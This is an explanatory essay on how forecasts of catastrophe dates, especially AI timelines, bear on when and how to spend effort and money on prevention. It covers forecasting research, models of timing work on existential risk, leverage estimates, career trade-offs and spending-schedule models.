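# How forecasts of imminent catastrophe shape the timing and allocation of effort to prevent it

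## Dated forecasts and the errors they can cause

When people work to prevent a catastrophe, their decisions about when to spend money and labour, and on what, depend on when they expect it to come. For example, a foundation that protects the towns below an old dam might have enough money to work for ten years when its engineers report that the dam may fail within two years. The foundation could patch the wall, which takes a few weeks and holds for about two years. It could start on a new spillway, which would make the dam permanently safe but takes four years to build. Or it could save its money until the engineers know more. The right choice depends on which of several things the engineers mean by "may fail within two years".

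A dated forecast is a prediction that a stated event will happen by or around a stated time, such as that a dam will fail by the end of 2028. A probability distribution over dates spreads the forecaster's belief across all the years in which the event might happen and includes some probability that it never will. A deadline is a date that people choose to act by. It may be based on a forecast, as climate deadlines usually are, but a town council can also set one because its budget year ends in March.

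### What a single date leaves out

Suppose the foundation presses its engineers for numbers. They give a 30% chance that the dam fails within two years, 20% that it fails in the three years after that, 20% in the next five, and 30% that it lasts longer or never fails. The median of this distribution, the date with half the probability on either side, is five years away. If the trustees hear only "five years", they will build the spillway, expect to finish with a year to spare, and skip the patch. That leaves the towns exposed in the 30% of cases where the dam fails within two years. If they hear only "two years", they will put everything into patches, and in seven cases out of ten they will have an old dam and no money to replace it. Trustees who have seen the whole distribution would probably keep patching the wall while they build the spillway.

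Real distributions can be much wider than this one. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) collected several people's AI "timelines", meaning their probability distributions over when a given level of AI will arrive. One of them was Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a prominent advocate of early dates. In March 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the likeliest single year for the arrival of AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord divided the same distribution by US presidential term and got 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. On these figures, a planner who prepared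 only for the likeliest term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

Ord thinks "four years" would be a bad summary of such a view, since almost everyone would hear it as "between three and five". Academics may mean a named year as a median, but most listeners treat it as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expected this to happen to *AI 2027*, which was meant as an illustration but which many outlets had reported as a sharp prediction. Planners also reduce forecasts to a single year themselves. A commenter on the 2025 forum post *Enough about AI timelines* complained that people plan too much around a median year.

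People can also misuse a wide distribution by considering only the part that suits them. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, notes that the experts also find it credible that it won't, and carries on as before.

Considering the full range of possible dates can change a decision. Ord used to think there was no time to write another book before transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He now estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, and that there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps roughly 80% of the value it would have had if AI were no concern. One reply to his essay objected that this calculation leaves out the possibility that effort aimed at the early dates may achieve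 more per hour.

### Checking a forecast and changing it

A forecast is falsifiable if it gives the event, the date and the probability precisely enough for later events to count against it. Many warnings are too vague for that. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), a paper on contests that score people's predictions, notes that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. Forecasters whose predictions haven't come true can also say that they were wrong only about the timing and that the event will still happen, though this is harder to defend if they gave a date.

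A fixed forecast is a dated forecast whose users keep to one date and have no procedure for revising it. A forecast can be fixed even if it is easy to falsify. A prophecy with a date, for example, is about as falsifiable as a prediction can be, but its believers may never intend to change it.

The best-known story about people who believed a dated forecast is unreliable. Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area, predicted a great flood for December 21, 1954. Three psychologists who had infiltrated her group wrote in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that the members clung to their belief after the date passed and began to recruit. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, examined newly unsealed archives and found that Martin recanted and the group dissolved. So even a fixed forecast can be corrected when its date arrives, but that is late for anyone who has to allocate money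 before then.

Good forecasters revise their estimates long before the forecast date. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. Entrants could change their estimates at any time until a question closed. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small revisions, while the weaker ones tended to re-enter their first estimate or to change it rarely and by a lot.

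That is a correlation, and skilled people might do both things for some other reason. Experimental evidence offers some support, though. Forecasting researchers writing in Scientific American describe giving an hour of training to about half their subjects, chosen at random. The trained group then revised more often, in smaller steps, and more accurately. The training could have improved accuracy in other ways too, but Atanasov and colleagues found that smaller revisions statistically accounted for at least part of its effect. Their forecasters also regularly received answers and scores, an advantage that people who forecast catastrophes mostly lack.

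### Effort at the wrong time or on the wrong thing

Mistimed effort is work or money spent earlier or later than the evidence at the time justified. The foundation would spend too early if it bought enough tents for the valley today, because tents rot in three years and the army could deliver the same ones overnight. It would spend too late if it waited for a better forecast, because the spillway takes four years to build and half the forecast's probability falls within the next five. Ord makes the second point about AI, arguing that waiting for the uncertainty to clear is a poor plan if it will clear only when the events arrive.

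Misallocated effort is work or money put into the wrong activities, places or scenarios, given the evidence available at the time. Effort can be too narrow, as when a foundation spends all its money on the dam in the news, though inspectors consider two others nearly as likely to fail. It can also be too broad, as when the foundation splits the money evenly among forty dams and can afford a siren for every valley but no spillways.

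A funder who misjudges when a threat will arrive may also prepare for the wrong mechanism, because how a threat arrives may depend on when it does. *Timing of existential risk mitigation*, a short overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives climate change as an example. If climate change does great damage within the next decade, the likely cause is some unforeseen feedback, while steady warming from industrial emissions matters more later.

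### Judging the decision afterwards

Both definitions depend on the evidence available at the time, but people are bad at judging decisions by that evidence alone once they know the outcome. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) told 692 people about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. About half the participants read that his physician decided to go ahead, and the rest read that the man himself did. They rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). When the physician had decided, the average rating was 1.81 among those who read that the operation had succeeded and 0.45 among those who read that it had failed, although the physician had the same information in both cases. When the patient had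 decided, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

A good forecast can look wrong when its date passes without the predicted event. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the things she gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. If her median dates are well calibrated, about half of them will pass before the event happens, and each of those will look like a failure to somebody.

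A forecaster's honest revisions may also look bad. In the dam example, if two years pass with no collapse and no new information, the engineers remove the 30% they had assigned to those years and rescale the remaining probabilities. If the probability was spread evenly within each period, their median moves from year five to between years eight and nine. To people in the towns, this will look like a prophet resetting the date, although the new median follows arithmetically from the original forecast.

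Patching a dam can be the right decision even if the dam would have stood without the patch. Suppose a patch costs $1 million and reliably prevents a collapse for two years, and a collapse would do $50 million of damage. If the chance of collapse is 30%, the patch prevents an expected $15 million of damage, though seven times out of ten it will look like a waste. The patch would break even at a 2% chance of collapse, so warnings that come true one time in fifty can be worth heeding, as long as a false alarm costs no more than the patch and people remain willing to listen the next time.

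These arguments could be used to excuse any missed forecast, but experts do not deserve a blanket excuse. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, the psychologist said that things political experts felt 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. We learn little about a forecaster when one predicted date passes without the event, but a good deal when many do, provided the forecasts concern different events. If ten people predict the same collapse and it doesn't happen, they have all been wrong about a single event. The most useful evidence for judging a particular decision is what the decision-makers wrote down beforehand: their probabilities, how long each option would take, and the options they rejected.

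### Warnings that defeat themselves

When a forecast date passes without a catastrophe, it may also mislead people because the warning may have led to the work that prevented it. If engineers warn that a dam will fail and a foundation patches the wall, the towns may see the dam still standing and conclude that the engineers were wrong.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) formalizes such cases. If *F* is the published forecast, a probability distribution over outcomes, and *Y* is the outcome, then *P*(*Y* | do(*F*)) is the distribution of outcomes after the forecaster publishes *F*. The forecast is correct if *F* = *P*(*Y* | do(*F*)), and self-defeating if publishing it makes the two distributions differ.

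Sometimes no published forecast can match the outcome it leads to. In a deliberately simple example about Covid-19, a government imposes social distancing only if the published probability of many cases is above one half. Cases stay low if it acts and soar if it doesn't, so a forecast of 80% leads to few cases and a forecast of 30% leads to many. Any probability the forecaster publishes will therefore be wrong, a problem sometimes called the prophet's dilemma.

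As a solution, Boeken and colleagues propose conditional forecasts, such as predicting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both predictions stay true whatever the government does. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and if nothing else influences both the action and the outcome. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes temperature projections of this form, giving a range for each of several pollution scenarios.

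Conditional forecasts can be only partly checked, because only one of the conditions ever comes about. This drawback matters a great deal for catastrophes. If the government imposes distancing, nobody observes what would have happened without it, and that was the part of the forecast that justified acting. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in prediction markets. When a market gives an outcome 85% and the other outcome follows, the market may have been wrong, or the high price may have prompted people to work against the favoured outcome. Observational data do not contain the comparison needed to tell which happened.

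A forecast can also help cause the event it predicts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) traces the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" to the sociologist Robert Merton, who used it in 1948 for a false belief that changes behaviour so that the belief comes true. The usual example is a rumour that a sound bank is failing, which leads depositors to withdraw their money and makes the bank fail.

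When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, the claim "Our warning prevented it" is sometimes true, but any forecaster who was wrong can also make it. Physical evidence can help distinguish the two cases. For example, a crew that opens a dam wall can see whether cracks ran through it. It can also help to compare the outcome with what happened in places that ignored the same warning, if there are any and they are otherwise alike.

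### What different kinds of evidence can establish

The same missing comparison limits most of what anyone can learn about how dated forecasts affect effort. Experimenters get around it by assigning people at random. Because Aiyer and colleagues' participants were assigned at random to read about a failed operation or not, the outcome must have caused the difference in average ratings, apart from sampling error. But people with careers and budgets at stake may not behave like volunteers reading a paragraph online. Surveys can reach those people, but if the ones who expect an early catastrophe also work differently, their expectation may have changed their work or resulted from it.

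Mathematical models show what a rational funder should do given certain probabilities and costs. They can prove that a plan is a mistake under those assumptions, but not that anyone has made it. Researchers who study false alarms usually compare places or periods with many alarms against those with few. These comparisons give better evidence of cause and effect in real life, but places with many alarms tend to be dangerous, and the danger alone may make people there respond differently.

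Histories of programmes and campaigns can show who knew what and when, and whether they gave the forecast as their reason for acting, but not what they would have done without it. The choice of cases can also mislead, because some are easier to find than others. Kelly argues that religious groups that survive failed prophecies are easier to study than defunct ones, which is partly why scholars came to believe that such groups survive. A history of famous warnings has a similar bias if people have forgotten the warnings that led to nothing.

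Groups concerned with AI risk have an unusually rich record of dated forecasts, published reasoning and grants. The catastrophe they fear has not happened, so nobody can yet judge their choices by the outcome, only by the evidence they had at the time.

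## How the expected date changes which work is worth doing

Some jobs, like buying tents, are best left until late, while others, like building a spillway, have to start early. Most of the careful writing on how to tell them apart is about existential risks (threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), especially from AI.

### What to do early and what to leave for later

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord gave one reason to delay work and four to do it soon. The reason to delay is what he called nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the less people can tell about what form it will take or how to deal with it. He imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer and may then learn that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have helped more than research, or that mainstream AI researchers were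 going to do the same work anyway. Ord didn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he thought she had relied on luck needlessly, because she would have known more about what to work on if she had waited.

By contrast, course setting, or working out whether the overall effort is heading the right way, is more useful early. If a movement is training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, each year's delay in noticing adds another year of the wrong training. Self-improvement is also more useful early. A degree is usually best taken at the start of a career, because that leaves more years to use it. Similarly, an organisation that can make itself more efficient or less likely to collapse benefits for longer if it does so early.

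Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. Money in the stock market might earn a few percent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much work in two or three decades. Recruiting can increase labour faster than that for a while, and Ord thought an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But this growth levels off once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to interest, and a movement that grows too quickly may lose its original values or fall apart.

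Ord's last reason for starting early was serial depth. Some research may have to be done in stages, just as builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. He was least sure of this reason, and the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

He thought specific research done now might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much now as later. He called both figures plausible but didn't derive either. He also allowed exceptions, because some early research helps people learn whether a risk is real, and a movement that never gets beyond abstractions will have trouble raising money or keeping its members.

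Ord's advice about which work to do first depended on the expected date of human-level AI. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, he favoured recruiting and course setting first, then building up flexible resources, then specialist technical work. By March 2026, his own median for transformative AI was 2038, twelve years away. By his own reasoning, the shorter timeline gives growth much less time to compound and makes specific research less speculative.

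The Effective Altruism Forum featured Ord's essay again twelve years after he wrote it, and asked readers whether people had spent the intervening decade on the right things. One commenter thought the field still lacked enough of the talent and power that big problems demand, and that other work had repeatedly taken resources from efforts that were growing well. This is only one person's opinion, but it describes the kind of error Ord had warned about.

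### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more work

Ord's argument treats the threat as decades away. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Cotton-Barratt asked what changes if nobody knows when the threat will arrive. Many people will have a chance to work on a threat that arrives in fifty years, but only those working today can do anything about one that arrives in five. If extra work brings diminishing returns, an hour spent preparing for an early arrival may achieve more, because fewer other hours will go into it.

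He turned this into a model with two scenarios. In S (soon), roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015. In L (later), it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. He left out the possibility that it takes longer still, since current work would then matter less. The value *v* of one more unit of work on a scenario is the probability *p* that the scenario comes about, times the chance *m* that the extra unit makes the difference between solving the safety problem and failing:

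*v*(S) = *p*(S) × *m*(S), and likewise for L.

To estimate *m*, he assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of a thousand or so. Suppose solving it could take anything from one researcher-year to a million, and each tenfold step is equally likely to contain the true figure. A field that puts in 100 researcher-years has covered two of the six steps, so it has a one in three chance of success. A field that puts in 1,000 has a one in two chance. Ten more researcher-years would add about 0.7 percentage points to the smaller field's chances and 0.07 to the larger one's. In general, the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total resources *r*, so each extra unit adds an amount proportional to 1/*r*.

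Cotton-Barratt then multiplied by a factor *n* for nearsightedness, which measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be. So *m* is proportional to *n*/*r*, and the comparison between the two scenarios becomes:

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, for estimates. Their median estimates were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later scenario would receive ten times the resources. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario, even though the early one was less likely. With the other two medians unchanged, extra work on the early scenario would be worth more as long as that scenario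 was more than one-fifteenth as likely as the later one.

The answer is sensitive to its assumptions, though. Only five people estimated the resource ratio, and their estimates ranged from 1.4 to 30. Using the lowest estimate of each quantity gives a result of about 0.12, and using the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt also warned that the result depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If returns diminished more slowly, so that an extra unit's effect was proportional to 1/√*r*, the same medians would give 1.04, which is nearly a tie.

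The calculation also assumes that work done today has no effect on how much others do later. Cotton-Barratt didn't believe this, so he built a second model in which work on each scenario attracts more work and the total grows exponentially until the problem arrives. If someone raises the total by 1% now, it stays 1% higher than it would have been. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase improves the odds by the same amount whether the total is large or small, so the arrival date doesn't affect the value of the work. That value does depend on how much work people have already done, because one more unit is a bigger percentage of a small total. The median estimate was that the later scenario had received three times as much work as the early one. The value of work on the early scenario relative to the later one is then 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, so work on the later scenario is worth about 1.5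 times as much.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to be somewhere between the two models. He concluded that neither scenario is several orders of magnitude more valuable to work on, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often be better than an ordinary opportunity in the other. He leaned weakly towards more work on early arrival, partly because he thought people would avoid it, since twenty years spent preparing for a 1% chance will very probably look like a waste afterwards. But he also thought that too much of this work could give the impression that AI was definitely coming soon. It would then look silly when nothing happened, which could make it harder to get attention for the more likely case.

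### Five hundred people and two possible dates

Today's workers also have reason to favor early scenarios, because nobody can work on them later. Suppose only 500 people work on AI safety, and transformative AI will arrive in exactly 10 years or exactly 20, with equal odds. Splitting the workers evenly between the two dates would favor the later one, because all 500 would turn to it if the first decade passed without transformative AI. The early scenario would then have received 2,500 person-years of work and the later one 7,500.

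To give each scenario 5,000 person-years, she has to put everyone on the early one for the entire first decade. This is also the best plan under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, which favour dividing the total of 10,000 person-years in proportion to the probabilities. If the early date had only a 20% chance, it should get 2,000 person-years, or 40% of the first decade's labour, which is still twice its probability.

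The size of this effect depends on how much work can happen between the two dates. If the later date were year 12, the second period would add only 1,000 person-years, and at equal odds the early scenario should get 60% of the first decade's work. If the later date were still year 20 but the workforce were going to triple after year 10, even a 25% chance of early arrival would justify putting everyone on the early scenario for the first decade.

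Person-years often aren't interchangeable, although the discussion so far has treated them as if they were. Suppose the best protection in the later scenario is a treaty that takes five years to negotiate, five to ratify and five more to set up a working inspectorate. If a team of 20 starts in year 10, the inspectors will be ready in year 25, five years too late, and adding the other 480 people won't help. The team has to start by year 5. Starting then would use 100 of the 5,000 person-years available in the first decade, or 2%. If each stage needed 300 people, the planner would face a much harder choice.

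The same is true of recruiting. If 40 people could double the workforce by year 10, they would use 400 person-years and add 5,000 person-years of work to the later scenario, but do little for the early one. The planner would need some other reason to reject the recruiting effort.

In *What timelines to act on* (2026), Delaney argued that it is easier to switch from planning for an early date to planning for a later one than the other way round, because anyone who discovers that there is more time also has time to make a new plan. He made an exception for work such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end. This supports first doing most of the work suited to early dates, along with slow work that has to begin now. How fast to spend money over such a period is a separate problem with its own models.

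### Whether effort counts for more if AI comes soon

Cotton-Barratt's ratio combines how likely each scenario is with how much good a unit of effort does in it. People in the AI debate call the second quantity leverage, and many of them think it is higher on short timelines. If AI arrives soon, governments will have had little time to take the problem seriously, so the few people already working on it will make up a large share of the total effort. Those people can also choose their work better, because they probably know which companies will build the system, roughly which techniques they will use, and which politicians will be in office.

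Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to *Broad Timelines*, added that AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, and that most interventions do more good where the danger is greater. He also expected people to think more clearly about a near and concrete problem. He thought work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates transfers less well in practice.

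There are good arguments on the other side. Many people in AI safety are young, and in ten years they will have more skill and more senior jobs. Some political proposals that have little chance under the current US administration may do better under a later one. Resources can also grow. According to Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's money and staff, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. Eight years at those rates would leave it with two to six times its current resources. But governments and other funders would also have eight more years to act, which would lower the value of each extra dollar.

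People disagree partly because they differ on how dangerous AI is overall. Delaney pointed out that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, and so should work on that. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain may focus instead on late arrival, where effort could still matter, because if humanity survives, it will probably be because AI came late. Both are looking for cases in which the outcome is uncertain. On a logistic curve, a common S-shaped model of success, an extra unit of effort does about five times as much when the chance of disaster is 50% as when it is 95%. Greenblatt's claim that riskier worlds offer more leverage therefore holds only up to a point.

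Forethought, a research organisation, compared three dates for the full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It separated the benefit of lowering the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans, from the benefit of improving the future if no takeover happens, for instance by preventing an AI-assisted coup. The distinction matters because preventing a takeover is worth less if the future that follows is likely to go badly for other reasons.

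To estimate how good that future would be, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill each multiplied four probabilities: that a tiny group doesn't end up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that enough people with good values hold power, and that those people don't then go wrong in their thinking or their bargaining. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable future, Taylor got 0.21 for arrival in 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045. MacAskill got 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043. They differ almost fivefold on the level for 2027, mostly because Taylor put the chance of good enough values at 57% and MacAskill put it at 16%. But both rated 2035 highest, by about 30% and 50% over 2027. (Taylor's four factors for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16. That narrows the gap between 2035 and 2045 but leaves the order unchanged.)

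These ratios imply that someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in a 2035 scenario has more leverage in a 2027 scenario only if she could cut the risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought found it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet that condition, and advised them to focus on the shorter dates. It advised funders to focus on dates closer to 2035. If AI arrives in 2027, there will be too few trained people and new projects to absorb tens of billions of dollars. By 2035 there may be many more, and funders may also be able to use AI systems as researchers, which would let them spend far more. For people working to improve a future without takeover, Forethought tentatively recommended dates more than ten years away, because their work only matters if no takeover happens, which is more likely when there is more time to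 prepare.

The split between workers and funders seems more reliable than the numerical estimates, because it depends on the fact that a skilled person can start work almost immediately while a billion dollars takes years to spend well. The estimates of the future's value depend on much more disputable judgements, especially that China is more likely to lead in AI if it arrives late, and that this would make a good future less likely. Taylor described most of her inputs as "illegible guesses", and the two authors admitted that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put 2027 first. The estimates also cover only leverage, so anyone making a decision would still have to multiply them by the probability of each date.

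### A master's degree, worked through

*Timelines to what?* (tlevin, 2026) considers how much a guess about leverage can change a decision, using the example of someone choosing between an entry-level policy job in January 2027 and a two-year master's degree that would make her 40% more effective each year afterwards. In the example, the benefit lasts until the end of 2036, by which time employers will care more about the rest of her résumé.

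If she plans around a single median date for transformative AI, say the end of 2033, the two options tie: seven years of ordinary work without the degree, or five years at 1.4 times the value with it. But tlevin thought she should ask when people will make the most important decisions about AI, some of which will come well before or after any technical milestone. In a conversation with tlevin, Greenblatt had endorsed a rough distribution that put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. This is noticeably later than his forecast for the technology, which gave an even chance of fully automated AI research by March 2031.

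The simplest method is to weight her work in each period by the importance of the decisions made then. Without the degree, she gets 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points by the end of 2036. With it, she misses the first 15 but gets 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree is the better choice.

Then tlevin adjusted for leverage, multiplying the weight on the period before 2029 by 3 and the weight on the period after 2036 by 1/3. Rescaled to total 100%, the four weights are about 44, 24, 19 and 13%, with the first up from 15%. The job now scores 87 and the degree 61.

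The multipliers came from an internal survey that the grantmaker Coefficient Giving ran in 2024, and the survey asked a slightly different question. tlevin allowed that they were "quite possibly" totally wrong, but thought the arguments for higher ratios about as good as those for lower ones. Other values give very different answers:

| Multipliers for the four periods | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 | Job now | Degree first |
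|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% | 87 | 61 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1/2 | 32% | 26% | 21% | 21% | 79 | 66 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% | 60 | 63 |
| 1/3, 1, 1, 3 | 3% | 15% | 12% | 71% | 29 | 37 |

With equal multipliers, the last period has the largest share of the weight instead of the first. The choice about the degree is even more sensitive to the multipliers. On these assumptions, the degree is the better choice if work in all periods is equally valuable, but the job is better once the early multiplier exceeds 1.2. The multiplier for years after 2036 doesn't affect that choice, because the degree's benefit has run out by then.

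Another problem with the method is that the multipliers compare worlds where AI arrives early with worlds where it arrives late, but Greenblatt's percentages are about when people make decisions. A law passed in 2028 could matter most in a world where AI arrives in 2040, and it isn't clear that such a law should get a multiplier of 3.

The example still shows that a person can think early arrival fairly unlikely and have good reason to plan for it. But that reason depends almost entirely on the leverage estimate, which has been scrutinized much less than the forecasts. tlevin did not go as far as advising everyone to avoid degrees. A master's remains useful in several possible worlds. Research aimed specifically at late arrival is harder to justify than a master's, because others will probably work on the same thing later, when they know much more about the technology.

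### Portfolios and single careers

Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* that people concerned about AI should hold a portfolio, with some work suited to each plausible date. He supported hedging, meaning giving early arrival somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, since the world will be least prepared for it. He thought governments, universities and civil society did far too little of this, while the communities already working on AI risk were hedging strongly. He suspected that some in those communities had gone further and were betting on an early date, though he admitted that it was hard to know the full range of their work.

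He argued that the world may be very different if AI comes late. If it arrives in 2035, other companies may lead the field after a crash, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have made strict regulation popular. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. Plans tailored to today's companies and politicians could be useless by then, and proposals that look hopeless now might be possible. He therefore advised people not to compromise their values to please whoever is currently in charge, and not to make claims that would discredit them if AI took longer than expected.

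Ord also thought people undervalued slow projects. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to donate part of their income to effective charities. Seventeen years later it had more than 10,000 members. A two-year plan would have missed nearly all of that growth. Ord picked this example himself, and one success doesn't show how often slow projects fail. But he also argued more generally that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so it can remain the best even after a large discount for the risk that AI comes first. He guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. That guess also accounted for the extra value of working on AI safety now, while it is neglected, which he said could sometimes matter more than the risk of finishing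 too late.

Greenblatt agreed with Ord that the distribution should be broad, but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 25% within two and a half years and about 50% within five. Those odds make early arrival likely enough to matter even without a multiplier. The objection he took most seriously was that a large share of the work should go towards improving the future after a successful transition, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. He didn't agree, but said he was very uncertain.

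A portfolio is also easier for a large funder than for one person or a small organisation. A foundation with a hundred grants can give sixty to work that pays off within three years and forty to slower projects. One person can't work at an AI company and rise through the civil service at the same time, and a five-person organisation that prepares for three different dates may finish nothing. They have to plan for one scenario, even if they think several are plausible.

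Delaney suggested that people at leading AI developers or in key government posts should plan for very early dates, and high-school students for later ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. As a rough default, he proposed acting on the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which there is a 30% chance of arrival. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, went further and argued that the date with a 10% chance should be the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI, because the whole world is at stake. He put that date in 2026. On Kokotajlo's distribution, the 10% date would be in 2027 and the 30% date in early 2029.

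A 10% rule makes sense for a precaution that people can complete by the date it sets. It is less helpful for a treaty that takes five years, because the only plan that meets the deadline may have almost no chance of working. The 30% rule allows more time, but it also reduces a wide distribution to a single date. Delaney called it very simplistic and said that, in theory, people should weigh the effects of their work across all the possible dates.

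In Cotton-Barratt's model, the early scenario is attractive because few resources will go into it. If hundreds of people read the same argument and all choose early dates, the resources grow and the advantage shrinks. Each person may have reasoned correctly about the value of adding one worker to a neglected area, but together they may have left the slow work undone. To avoid that, someone choosing a scenario needs to know roughly how many others have chosen it, and both Ord and Delaney wrote in 2026 without such a count.

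## Models of how fast to spend when the date is uncertain

A funder who invests money can usually spend more later, but the savings are useless if the catastrophe comes first. People who worry about AI have built several models of this trade-off. An example with only two dates includes most of the factors that determine the models' results.

### Spending now or in ten years

Suppose a foundation has $100 million for research that would protect people against some threat. It can spend the money now or in ten years, when its savings will have doubled. There is a probability *p* that the threat arrives before then, which would make the savings worthless. If the threat arrives later, all the research helps, whenever the foundation paid for it.

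If every dollar buys the same amount of research, a dollar spent now is worth 1. A dollar saved becomes two dollars, but they matter only if the threat comes late, so the saved dollar is worth 2 × (1 − *p*). The foundation should spend everything now if *p* is above 50% and save everything if it is below. If savings grew by half instead of doubling, the threshold would be 33%.

Returns usually diminish, though. Suppose the amount of research rises with the square root of spending, so that four times the money buys twice the research. The foundation should then split its budget so that the last dollar spent now does as much good as the last dollar saved. That means spending 1/(1 + 2(1 − *p*)²) of its budget now, which is $44 million if *p* is 20%, $67 million if it is 50% and $93 million if it is 80%. With constant returns, a foundation that put *p* at 20% would have saved its whole budget.

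The best amount to spend now also depends on how long research stays useful. If half of the early work is obsolete after ten years, that amount falls from $44 million to $22 million at a *p* of 20%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of when to pause AI development for extra safety research, has a similar trade-off. Early knowledge protects more of the development still to come, but more of that knowledge goes out of date before the later systems arrive.

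Moderate mistakes about *p* do little harm in this example. A foundation that puts *p* at 40% when the right figure is 60% spends $58 million now instead of $76 million, and achieves about 2% less than it could have. One that puts *p* at 20% when the right figure is 80% achieves about 16% less. The losses are exactly the same if the estimate and the right figure are swapped.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

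Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, treated the same problem year by year. They imagined one funder who controls all the money for reducing the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI. Each year the funder spends *x* on research and *y* on influence over AI developers and policy, and invests the rest. If *M* is the funder's money and *r* its growth rate, then

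change in *M* per year = *rM* − *x* − *y*.

In the model, *M* starts at $4 billion in 2022, and *r* starts at 20% and falls towards 8.5%. The high initial rate reflects new donors as well as investment returns.

The stock of research, *R*, includes technical knowledge and trained researchers. With Cook's best guesses for the inputs,

change in *R* per year = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*.

The exponent produces diminishing returns, since doubling the money spent in a year yields only 23% more new research. The last term makes 3% of the stock obsolete each year. For the stock of influence, *I*, the equation is

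change in *I* per year = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*.

Returns to spending on influence diminish faster, but people who already have influence find it easier to get more. Influence fades quickly, with a half-life of less than three years. The factor *c* falls over time as other groups compete to influence the same developers, until a unit of influence costs 50 times what it did in 2015.

Research and influence combine into a single number, preparedness (*S*). The user of the model decides how far one can substitute for the other. If AGI arrives at a given moment, the chance that it goes well follows an S-shaped curve:

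*Q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))).

Here *S*₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds and *l* sets how steep the curve is. Since nobody knows the arrival date, the model weights *Q* at each time *t* by *p*(*t*), the probability density of AGI arriving then. It also applies a discount of 2% a year for other catastrophes that might make the work irrelevant:

*U* = ∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*.

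A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest *U*, though it may not always find the best one.

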